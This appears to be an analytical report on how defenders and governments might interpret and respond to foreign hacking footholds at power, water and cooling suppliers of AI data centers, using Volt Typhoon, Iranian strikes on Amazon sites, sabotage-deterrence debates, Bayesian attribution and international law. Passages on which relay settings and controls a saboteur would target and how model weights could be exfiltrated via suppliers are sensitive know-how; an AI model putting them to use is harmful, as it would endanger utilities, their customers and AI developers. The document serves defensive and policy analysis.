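Pre-positioning lets an intruder do the slow work before a crisis, but the utility may replace its equipment or find the intruder in the meantime, as Littleton's did. The intruder also has to keep studying the data center, because its power supply may change several times as the site grows.

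Maschmeyer's argument is less reassuring about short interruptions. Stopping one poorly protected site for an afternoon would require only a modest effect, which Russian hackers achieved twice in Ukraine. Destroying a site's transformers, or stopping many well-protected sites at once, would require deep access to several networks and a good idea of how each would respond.

A state willing to attack openly can cause lasting damage more simply with drones. The American Security Project reports that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. A drone attack requires no passwords or relay diagrams, but the attacker cannot easily hide its responsibility.

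## Why might a rival want a foothold there?

A state at open war can bomb a data center, as Iran did. A foothold at the site's power, water or network supplier is more useful to a state that wants to act in secret, from far away, or before any war begins. Such a state might be preparing to disrupt the supplier and have no interest in the data center. Or it might want to cut off an enemy military's computing power, hold back a rival's AI program, watch what the site is doing, or find a way to reach the AI models.

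Volt Typhoon is only an analogy here, so the case for each purpose rests mostly on what a rival would gain and how states have behaved elsewhere.

### The data center as a bystander

The simplest explanation is that the intruder is preparing for war in general and the data center happens to be one of the utility's customers. Officials think Volt Typhoon entered utilities to slow the American military, frighten the public or deter Washington, all of which it could do through a utility that serves no data centers.

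Such a group could easily end up near an AI site by coincidence. If a group broke into 200 of 3,000 utilities with no thought of AI, and 60 of them supplied an AI data center, the group would on average be inside four of those 60. The chance that it was inside at least one would be about 98%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a coincidence grows as companies build more sites.

A wartime planner might also care about the data center only for its effect on the grid, and try to deliberately cause a mass disconnection like the accidental one in Northern Virginia in July 2026. PJM rebalanced the grid quickly that time.

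Coincidence is a poor explanation for an intrusion at a supplier that has few customers besides data centers. An intruder who wants to black out a town would gain little from breaching a gas plant built to power one campus, or a contractor that only maintains cooling controls in data centers.

### Taking computing power away from an enemy

Armed forces rent computing from the same companies that serve banks and shops. If they use it to run AI models that sort intelligence, an enemy might want to cut off that computing in the first hours of a war. Clancy and Naugle make this case in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), comparing data centers to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, which also included the facilities that served those sites. They list electricity and water among the resources a state could attack to weaken a rival's AI, through cyberattacks as well as bombing. Their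 model is a diagram of causes and effects that they have not yet tested with data.

The best evidence that a state would act this way is Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and the water used to put out fires caused more damage.

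Two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. This disrupted banking, payments, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software. Amazon normally shifts work to other data centers when one fails, but Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing several data centers in the same zone could leave too little capacity.

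Iran's Fars news agency said that the Revolutionary Guard deliberately hit Amazon data centers because the company supported the American military. TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* treated this as unverified. The Guard has since claimed responsibility and given the same reason, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

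A military motive is plausible. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence functions. However, *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. The known harm was to civilians. Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, as one internet analyst suggested in Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

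The disruption looked limited in the first few days, but Hindustan Times reported that more than six months later, over 130 computing services were still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions from backups or copies.

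Some of the damage in Bahrain may date from later attacks. Iran struck an Amazon site there again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian state media later claimed that Iranian cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

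An attack through a foothold would probably do far less damage than the drones, since hackers have mostly caused outages of hours or days. But an operator in China could log in to a utility in Virginia, where China could not easily send drones. After an outage, the military could still move its work to another site, as Amazon's customers did, unless it relied on a few sites or the others had no spare chips. An outage at a site that only trains models would hardly affect a war already under way, because soldiers use models that are already trained.

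### Slowing a rival's AI programme

A state that feared a rival's AI might want to delay it while the two countries were still at peace. The best-known version of this argument comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has four steps:

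1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the developers lost control of the AI.
3. The rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project. They could do so because it would need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily.
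4. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, including attacks on cooling systems and nearby power plants, with bombing as the last resort.

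A foothold at a supplier would be a natural way to prepare for cyberattacks on AI data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", but they give no example of one doing so. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, which covertly slowed a nuclear programme that the attackers feared.

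Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would work because companies can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. Calculations for a site with 100,000 chips support them. A six-hour power cut would delay a training run by about 8.5 hours, so a rival would need roughly 250 such cuts to delay it by 90 days, and the utility would find the intruder long before then. A serious delay would require destroying equipment such as transformers or blocking the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block that supply for months or years. A rival could also delay a site before it is built by stirring up local opposition to new data centers and the power and water projects they need, as Clancy and Naugle suggest.

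Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage does not have to stop a project to be useful. Small disruptions could convey a rival's growing alarm and force the developers to spend money on protection instead of research. But an outage conveys alarm only if the owner realises that it was deliberate, and a company that blames a faulty breaker will just replace it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who was responsible, which is true if the developers already suspect a rival.

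The threat of sabotage may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to carry out sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also finds the basic threat not credible and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead.

Wildeford and Delaney add that AI development has no obvious red line comparable to a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at the point where AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also argue that vague warnings can deter, because nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington never said exactly what would provoke a response. But those warnings did not keep Volt Typhoon out of American utilities, so a state might be afraid to cause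 an outage and still be willing to prepare one.

David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that the final leap to superintelligence could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections the leap takes months or years. If Abecassis is right, footholds become more attractive, because only a state that already had access could act in time.

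A foothold would also make mistakes more dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that China is about to pull ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry this risk, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a government with a foothold already in place could act on a false alarm the same day, when it would otherwise have months to discover its error.

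The two sides also disagree about how well to protect data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend the opposite, arguing that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict.

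Whoever is right about the data centers, leaving a public utility open to intruders is hard to justify, because its other customers need power and water. MAIM's supporters also want companies to build data centers in remote places, so that an attack would not kill civilians. Many of those sites would depend on small rural utilities, which are the least able to search for intruders.

### Watching the site from outside

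A rival might want a foothold only to learn what an AI company is doing. The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so power use and cooling load both give a rough measure of how hard the chips are working.

An intruder who saw a site drawing 150 MW could estimate that it had about 100,000 chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The same reading would mean 150,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each or 75,000 at 2 kilowatts, so the estimate could be off by a factor of two unless the intruder knew which chips the company had bought.

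Readings over time could also suggest what the chips were doing. Training usually involves long, intensive computation and fairly predictable power use, while demand from users goes up and down. Clancy and Naugle use forecasts that assume training servers are busy 80% of the time and servers answering users are busy 40%. A steady load that lasted three months might therefore be a training run. But Clancy and Naugle note that AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, are starting to need almost as much computing as training, so their power use will become harder to tell apart.

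Network traffic could also give a rival clues about a data center's work. Heavy traffic that rises in the morning and falls at night suggests that the site serves users, and a large transfer to other sites might mean that a new model is ready. If the AI company encrypts its traffic, a foothold at the telecommunications company would reveal the amount and timing but not the contents.

None of these measurements would reveal how capable a model was. A failed training run uses as much electricity as a successful one, and better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same power. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because its Chinese developers had needed much less money and infrastructure than their American competitors.

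Even so, the readings could matter to a state that had agreed with a rival to limit AI and doubted that the rival was complying. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect violations. They suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centers and systems for checking where chips are. Until governments agree on such checks, each would have to rely on spying.

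Utility data would be most useful for detecting a broken promise to stop work altogether. If a company said it had paused training at a site with no other use, and the site drew full power for weeks, the rival would have good reason to be suspicious. The data would be much less useful for checking a limit on the size of training runs. Ten runs on 10,000 chips each would look much the same in substation data as one run on 100,000.

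A spy could learn some of this without a break-in, since satellites can photograph large sites and companies often announce their capacity. An intruder on the utility's IT network might also find monthly totals of the site's power use in billing records, without reaching the operational technology (OT). Only a spy tracking the site hour by hour would need live readings. The company could also hide part of its activity by generating its own power or dividing a run between sites.

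Watching could be as provocative as preparing sabotage. The account that lets an engineer read a substation's meters may also let them open its breakers, so a defender who found an intruder using it would have reason to fear sabotage. This is another case of Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma, though here the intruder might even be watching to help an arms agreement work.

### A route to the models

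The most valuable thing in an AI data center may be the file containing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copied the file could run the model on their own chips without paying to train it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. According to a reply published under their article, theft could serve some of the same purpose as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the US and China.

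A rival might get in through a supplier. The contractor that maintains a site's cooling may have remote access to its building controls, and an administrator may use the same computer for those controls and the company's IT network. The FBI found this kind of link among Volt Typhoon's victims.

Most utilities would be a poor starting point for reaching an AI company's models, though. A water company may be connected to the data center only by a pipe and a meter. Even an intruder in the data center's building controls would have to reach the IT network and then the storage that holds the models, risking discovery at each step.

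Copying the file out could also take a long time. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each is one terabyte, which would take about 93 days to send at one megabit per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. The intruder would therefore have to find a much faster connection than a cooling system normally needs, and a transfer of that size would be easier to notice than a few engineering diagrams.

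A rival trying to steal from an AI lab probably has easier routes than nearby infrastructure. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI labs "remarkably lax", and a thief who could steal an employee's password would have little reason to start with a water utility. Suppliers would become more attractive targets as the labs improved their own defences.

### Uses before a war

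US officials believe that Volt Typhoon was saving its footholds for a war or major crisis. A rival planning to disrupt a utility or cut off an enemy's computing power would also save its footholds at an AI data center's suppliers for such a moment. But a rival that wanted to slow the site's work, watch it or steal its models could use a foothold in peacetime, perhaps within days of getting in. The start of a large training run might matter more to that rival than a crisis over Taiwan.

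## How would defenders decide what such a foothold means?

An engineer who finds a foothold at an AI data center's supplier will probably see a stolen password, some odd log-ins and perhaps a few copied files. A rival who wanted to watch the site, sabotage it, steal from it or prepare for a wider war could have left the same traces. The engineer can estimate how likely each explanation is but can rarely prove one. But removing the intruder requires much less certainty than punishing a foreign government.

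### How the cybersecurity dilemma works

Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma begins with states' reasons for breaking into networks early. One is to prepare for a possible war. Kello's *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (2017) gives the example of Nitro Zeus, in which American hackers entered Iranian networks in case nuclear diplomacy failed.

A state that only wants to protect itself also has a reason to break in. In an excerpt from his book, Buchanan describes how the National Security Agency dealt with a Chinese hacking group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The agency's hackers traced the group and broke into five of the computers it worked from. They found the source code of new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. This helped the agency defend American networks, but a Chinese technician who discovered the intrusion would have seen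 only foreign hackers inside Chinese computers.

The victim can't see the intruder's purpose, and that purpose may change. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, which Buchanan co-wrote, cites evidence that the first Ukrainian blackout began as a spying operation. More frequent communication with an implanted program might mean an attack is coming, but ordinary spying can look the same. The intruder can't easily reassure the victim either. Admitting to the foothold would let the victim close it, and a promise never to use it for sabotage would be hard to believe.

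The victim therefore tends to assume the worst. Kello explains that states judge threats mainly by what a rival could do, because it may be too late to respond by the time the rival's aims are clear. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* adds that leaders in a crisis already suspect their rival, and that anger may make them readier to retaliate. An intrusion that a government's own specialists consider routine may also alarm its senior officials. After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, the defense secretary, Ash Carter, said it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks", whatever the motive.

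Defenders can find out more by breaking into the intruder's own networks. The United States did this after discovering Moonlight Maze, a Russian operation against unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999. If Russia had noticed, it would have had the same reasons for fear as the United States.

The same could happen over an AI data center. American officials who found a Chinese foothold at a substation might break into Chinese networks to learn what it was for. Chinese officials who discovered that intrusion might take it as preparation for an attack on China's own data centers and intrude further, and the cycle could continue even if neither government wanted a fight.

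### Has it ever led to war?

No state is publicly known to have used military force against another state in response to hacking, so many scholars doubt that the dilemma is as dangerous as Buchanan suggests. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which the states mostly responded to minor intrusions in kind. The paper names two cases in which a state did use force, an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. In both cases the target was an armed group with little ability to escalate.

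They give four reasons for this restraint:

- A state that wants to hit back through a computer network may have no access to a suitable target at that moment.
- The effects of such an attack are uncertain and often small.
- Using a foothold reveals it, so the state loses a source of intelligence.
- Hacking seldom does enough harm to make bombing seem a reasonable reply.

Pre-positioning weakens the first reason, because a state with footholds already has access when a crisis begins. The other three still apply to an AI data center's suppliers. The outages hackers have caused were mostly short, and a rival that cut the power to a site would probably lose its means of watching that site.

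In *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), Nye, Kollars and colleagues debated the book with Buchanan. Jon Lindsay argued that access is so useful for spying that an intruder will hesitate to risk it on sabotage. He also thought Cold War spying had taught each side what the other cared about, which may have helped them avoid worse conflicts. Nina Kollars pointed out that a government may hold back because it cannot tell whether a state or private hackers were responsible. Rebecca Slayton observed that security companies profit from anxiety about intrusions and that officials use it to seek larger budgets. The fear that drives the dilemma may therefore come partly from within the victim's country.

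Experiments also point towards restraint. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reaches a similar conclusion, but it relies on the same two scholars' surveys, so it adds little independent support. The Cato Institute published data for 2000 to 2016 that show few aggressive attacks.

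None of this evidence comes from the situation that worries Buchanan most. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that such a crisis could reverse the usual pattern, in which hacking can replace violence in calmer times. In June 2019, for example, President Trump cancelled airstrikes on Iran but allowed a cyber operation, and Iran did not respond violently. Once war seems likely, however, each side has a reason to use its footholds before the other closes them.

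Buchanan replied to the roundtable that the evidence was "mixed" because states have misread intrusions even when no war followed. During Solar Sunrise, a 1998 break-in at American military networks, officials feared that Iraq was about to attack. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

The critics have good evidence that states usually react calmly to hacking, but a calm government can still be wrong about an intruder's purpose. The American response to Volt Typhoon fits both sides of the debate, because US officials concluded that the group was preparing for disruption, yet the responses they have made public were issuing warnings, removing malware from routers and making diplomatic complaints.

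Discovering a foothold near an AI data center would be more dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan than in a quiet year. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons may feel pressure to use them first. That pressure would be much weaker at a training site, which has no weapons to launch.

### Do the Volt Typhoon clues still work near an AI site?

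US agencies judged the group's purpose by its choice of victims and its behaviour inside their networks. Near an AI data center, a spy would have more reason to choose the same victims and behave in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival AI projects and preparation of cyberattacks on AI data centers as parts of one deterrence policy, so a government might want a single foothold for both.

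Of the clues that point to planned sabotage, the choice of a victim with no secrets worth stealing weakens most near AI data centers. Littleton's utility had little to interest a spy, but a rival might watch a substation that feeds a leading AI developer's data center just for its power readings.

The small amount of stolen data would be very weak evidence of an intruder's purpose at such a site, because a spy who recorded its power use every minute, at 20 bytes a reading, would collect only about 10 megabytes in a year. The timing of the transfers would be more useful. Readings that left the network every day would suggest spying, while months without transfers would fit an intruder who was saving the access for later.

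Volt Typhoon's reputation for stealing little data should now be treated with caution. Help Net Security reports that the group reserved its Silent Train relay network for its more sensitive work, including copying data out of victims' networks.

Long stays and repeated password thefts also fit both explanations, because a rival might want to follow several training runs over several years. If the intruder logged in more often whenever the company began a large run, that would suggest an interest in AI. But a group that logs in once a month leaves only 12 logins a year to compare with the company's calendar, and some would coincide with the start of a run by chance.

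Interest in operational technology (OT) is still the best clue to sabotage, though a weaker one than at Littleton. The live readings a spy would want often come from the OT, so merely entering it no longer suggests sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* similarly states that intruders in industrial control systems are more likely to be preparing an attack than gathering intelligence, "but this is not always the case".

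Investigators should therefore ask what the intruder did beyond reading the meters. A spy has little use for the settings that tell protective relays when to disconnect a transformer, or for the procedure staff follow to restore power by hand. Someone planning a long outage would want both. An attempt to operate a breaker, even briefly, would be even stronger evidence of planned sabotage. Access to an account that can operate breakers is weaker evidence, because the intruder may have needed that account to see the readings.

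Investigators can infer less from location than they could on Guam, because a group that breaks into many utilities may reach an AI site's supplier by chance. A pattern across several victims would be more informative. If 60 of 3,000 utilities supply AI data centers and a group breaks into three utilities at random, the chance that all three supply AI data centers is about 1 in 130,000.

That calculation assumes that all 3,000 utilities searched equally hard. If AI companies had paid only their own suppliers to look for intruders, the footholds found would be at those suppliers. Investigators would have to compare the suppliers with utilities that had searched just as thoroughly but did not serve an AI site. Even if footholds were still more common at the suppliers, that would show only that the group cared about AI, not whether it wanted to watch the sites or shut them down.

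### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a weaker clue can change the conclusion. Suppose investigators think, before looking closely, that there is a 70% chance an intruder is spying, a 25% chance it is preparing an attack and a 5% chance its presence is incidental, meaning it got in by accident or on the way to another network. An intruder doing both counts as preparing an attack.

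They then estimate how likely each kind of intruder would be to leave the evidence they found. At an ordinary small utility, a spy would rarely stay for years and study the equipment, so they put the likelihood at 5% for a spy, 60% for an intruder preparing an attack and 20% for an incidental intruder. Near an AI data center, a spy might well do both, so they put the likelihoods at 50%, 40% and 30% respectively.

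| Explanation | Chance at the start | Likelihood of the evidence at a small utility | Chance afterwards | Likelihood of the evidence near an AI site | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | 70% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 75% |
| Preparing an attack | 25% | 60% | 77% | 40% | 22% |
| Incidental | 5% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 3% |

To get the new chances, the investigators multiply each starting chance by its likelihood and divide by the total. For preparation at the small utility, the calculation is:

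(0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20) = 0.15 ÷ 0.195 = about 77%

Near the AI data center, the same steps give 0.10 ÷ 0.465, or about 22%. This is slightly below the defenders' initial 25% because the evidence there is a little more typical of a spy.

These numbers are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and the first column is the hardest to guess because nobody knows how many undiscovered spies there are in American utilities. But the method helps analysts find where they disagree, since two people who reach 77% and 22% can check whether they started with different probabilities or made different assumptions about how a spy behaves.

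### How sure is sure enough?

A 22% chance that an intruder is preparing sabotage can be reason enough to remove them. Suppose that removal costs 1 unit, including new passwords, staff time and perhaps a rebuilt network, and that sabotage would cost 20 units. Suppose also that an intruder who is preparing sabotage will eventually carry it out if nobody acts. Removal is then worthwhile whenever the chance of preparation is above 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. At 22%, ignoring the intruder would cost about 4.4 units on average.

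The threshold depends on the assumption that the intruder will eventually attack, but footholds may exist for a war that never comes. If only one in four of these intruders ever carried out the sabotage, the threshold would rise to 20%, and 22% would only just justify eviction. Counting the harm from spying would lower the threshold again.

Defenders don't always have to evict an intruder immediately, since investigators may learn from watching for a while, as they did at Littleton. If an intruder who is preparing an attack has a 2% chance of striking in a given month, a month's delay adds an expected loss of about 0.09 units (22% × 2% × 20), and the knowledge gained could easily be worth that much. During a crisis over Taiwan, the chance of a strike might be 50%, which would raise the expected loss to 2.2 units, more than twice the cost of eviction.

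Retaliation requires much more confidence, because a government that mistakes a spy for a saboteur and retaliates may start the spiral Buchanan describes. Suppose that retaliating against an intruder who was preparing an attack gains 5 units by discouraging others, and that retaliating against one who was not loses 45. Retaliation then produces an average gain only if the chance that the intruder was preparing an attack is above 90%. Even at 77%, it would lose 6.5 units on average.

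If the punishment were milder, so that a mistake did only 15 units of harm, the threshold would be 75%, and 77% would be just enough. But the government also has to be right about who did it. If it is 77% sure of the purpose and, separately, 90% sure which country is responsible, it is about 69% sure of both.

A utility can change its passwords without knowing who the intruder is or what they want. The intruder's purpose matters far more to the government, which has to decide whether to accuse or punish another country.

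### The same intruder in three places

A shared regional utility is the closest of the three cases to Littleton. It might supply several towns, a hospital, a military base and one AI data center. Most of the clues from 2024 still apply, but the data center gives a spy a reason to be there. If that raised the probability of seeing this evidence from a spy from 5% to 15%, the chance of preparation would fall from 77% to 57%.

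Investigators could learn more about the intruder's purpose from where it looked. A group that had copied plans of the whole network would probably be preparing to disrupt service across the region, and the data center would be one of many customers affected. A group that had accessed only the data center's meter would more likely be monitoring the data center. An AI company that heard of the intrusion might assume it was the target, and a government that believed the company might misread preparation for a general war as an attack on the American AI industry.

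If an intruder is found at a substation that serves only an AI data center, its interest in the site is fairly clear but its purpose is not, and the estimated chance that it is preparing an attack is 22%. Suppose investigators then discovered that the intruder had copied the relay settings, which 50% of intruders preparing an attack would do, but only 5% of the others. The chance that it is preparing an attack would rise to about 73%.

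The utility that owns the substation may not have enough reason to act on the lower figure. In the example, sabotage costs 20 units, but the AI company would suffer most of that loss. If the utility bore only 4 units, evicting the intruder would save it money only if the chance of preparation was above 25%. It might therefore do nothing at 22%, even though eviction would be well worth its cost to the two companies together. The AI company could solve this by paying for the eviction, provided the utility told it about the intruder.

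A foothold in the site's own cooling controls is the most urgent of the three because the intruder has already reached equipment that can interrupt the site's operations. The operator bears the costs of both eviction and sabotage, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone else to pay. It may also be able to cut off a contractor's remote access the same day. If that reduced the cost of eviction to half a unit, the threshold would fall to 2.5%.

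An intruder's purpose might be easier to determine at an AI data center. A thief who wanted the AI models would try to move from the cooling controls towards the IT network and the storage behind it. A saboteur would have more reason to study the pumps, temperature alarms and safety cut-outs. Someone watching the chips' workload would need little more than temperature and flow readings. An intruder who had only just arrived might have done none of these things, so the operator should respond without waiting to learn the purpose.

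The contractor could have other customers, such as hospitals and office blocks, and the intruder may have been targeting one of them. Defenders would then have a reason to warn those customers before accusing anyone of attacking the AI company.

### How the 2024 judgement could mislead

Investigators who find a quiet Chinese intruder in an American utility can reasonably take into account what US agencies concluded about Volt Typhoon in 2024. Preparation was a rare explanation in the record up to 2014, and a confirmed campaign makes it less rare. But if that conclusion led them to raise their starting estimate of preparation from 25% to 50%, and to lower their estimate of spying to 45%, the weak evidence near an AI data center would leave them with a 45% estimate of preparation instead of 22%, even though the intruder had done nothing different.

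The group's name can have the same effect. According to The Vanguard USA, Lumen interpreted Silent Train's choice of targets as preparation for disruption. An analyst who had never heard of Volt Typhoon would probably have suspected espionage first, because most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities.

Descriptions of the victims can add to the problem. According to the introduction to Kapko's article, the group infiltrated "hundreds of critical infrastructure networks". The phrase may be accurate, because the official US list of critical infrastructure includes government facilities and the defence industry, but many readers will picture power stations and waterworks.

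Other Chinese groups now break into the same places as Volt Typhoon. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long campaign that targeted both the Energy Department and power companies. A defender who assumed that any Chinese hacker in a power company was Volt Typhoon could therefore misidentify the group and so misjudge its purpose.

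Historical comparisons can distort judgement in a similar way. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast on hacking and nuclear weapons, a guest warns that comparisons with Pearl Harbor or the 2001 terrorist attacks draw attention to worst cases or unlikely events. Volt Typhoon is a much closer comparison for a foothold at an AI data center's supplier, so the differences are easier to overlook.

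The judgement could also make defenders too relaxed. Having learned that small thefts and an interest in equipment suggest sabotage, they might dismiss an intruder who copies a lot of office files as an ordinary spy. A state preparing an attack could copy such files to look like one, since American agencies have published the clues that gave Volt Typhoon away.

Investigators could reduce these errors by writing down how likely each piece of evidence would be if the intruder were a spy, a saboteur or an accidental visitor, before they learn which group is suspected. They could then count the group's history once, in their starting estimate, without also letting it change how they read each log-in.

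## How may a state respond to a foothold that has not been used?

A government that finds foreign hackers in one of its utilities can remove them, name the country it blames and impose sanctions without proving that anyone broke international law. It needs a stronger legal case for harsher responses, such as disabling servers in the other country. Lawyers disagree about whether an intrusion that has caused no damage is enough to justify those responses.

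### Sovereignty

A state has authority over the computers on its territory. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, part of an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, notes that this authority covers private as well as public infrastructure. A foreign intrusion into a private water company therefore raises the same legal question as one into a ministry.

The best-known attempt to answer that question is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the centre's invitation. It records the experts' view of existing law and does not bind states. Rule 4 prohibits states from violating one another's sovereignty through cyber operations. The Hoover Institution's *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty* calls the rule banal when read alone, since its meaning depends on what counts as a violation.

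The experts considered how far an operation infringes a state's territory, and whether it interferes with work that only governments do, such as running elections. They agreed that a remote operation is a violation if it causes physical damage, and that it can be one if it stops equipment from working. They were divided on operations with lesser effects. Some would have counted planting malware or installing a back door as a violation, but most would not. In the majority's view, a dormant program in a substation would not be a violation until it stopped equipment from working.

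By that test, Volt Typhoon's known footholds probably did not violate American sovereignty. An American lawyer could argue that the utility in Littleton lost working equipment because it rebuilt its network. But the old network worked until the utility replaced it as a precaution.

The answer can also depend on how the intruder gets in. Most of the experts thought that a foreign agent violates a country's sovereignty by entering it and plugging an infected memory stick into a computer there, because the agent is physically on its territory. Sending the same malware over the internet might not violate sovereignty.

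Governments disagree more sharply than the experts did. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that a state that breaks into French computer systems may violate French sovereignty. On that view, a foothold could be unlawful as soon as the intruder gains access.

According to Lawfare, the United Kingdom has said since 2018 that international law does not yet contain a separate rule on sovereignty that hackers could break, and it relies instead on a broad ban on intervention. An article published by the European Society of International Law calls Britain the "arch sceptic" and notes that most states with a declared position accept that sovereignty applies online. Those states disagree on how much an intruder has to do to violate it.

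The American position is close to the British one. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that state practice was not consistent enough to show that international law generally forbids cyber operations in another country without its consent. If he was right, the United States cannot easily argue that China broke the law just by being in Littleton's network.

Lahmann (2021) takes a position between the two. He argues that sovereignty is not itself a rule, but that lawyers can derive rules from it that protect a state's territory and independence beyond the bans on intervention and force. A future rule could therefore prohibit footholds in power stations, but states would have to accept it first.

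### Spying

Lawyers do not generally consider peacetime espionage unlawful in itself, though the way a spy carries it out can be. Diplomatic correspondence is a clear exception, because international law protects a diplomatic mission's official correspondence wherever it is (CCDCOE, *Scenario 02*). A water company's engineering diagrams have no comparable protection.

This gives a state caught with a foothold a reason to call it spying. Calling the intrusions spying would give China a better legal defence than admitting it was preparing an attack, but China would have to drop its claim that Volt Typhoon is not Chinese. Wang Lei also reportedly connected the intrusions with Taiwan at Geneva, which makes the spying defence harder to sustain.

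### Intervention and threats

The ban on intervention protects decisions that a state is entitled to make for itself. *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* (2025) explains that a state may not "induce or compel" another to act where it should be able to act freely. A hidden foothold does not compel the target state to do anything.

Discovery can change this. If China threatened to cut off US water and power unless Washington stayed out of a war over Taiwan, it would be using the footholds to force a choice that belongs to the United States. Wang's reported remarks were too ambiguous to establish such a demand. Britain's broader version of the rule does not go much further, since the energy example its attorney general gave in 2022 concerned hackers who disrupt supplies.

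*The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* argues that China's understanding of intervention changes according to who is interfering with whom. Beijing could therefore condemn an American foothold in a Chinese power company as intervention without accepting that its own footholds in US infrastructure were also intervention.

The United Nations Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself. The Tallinn experts thought that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be an unlawful use of force, and that a state has to communicate the threat in some way. By that standard, a foothold that its owner tries hard to hide is not an unlawful threat.

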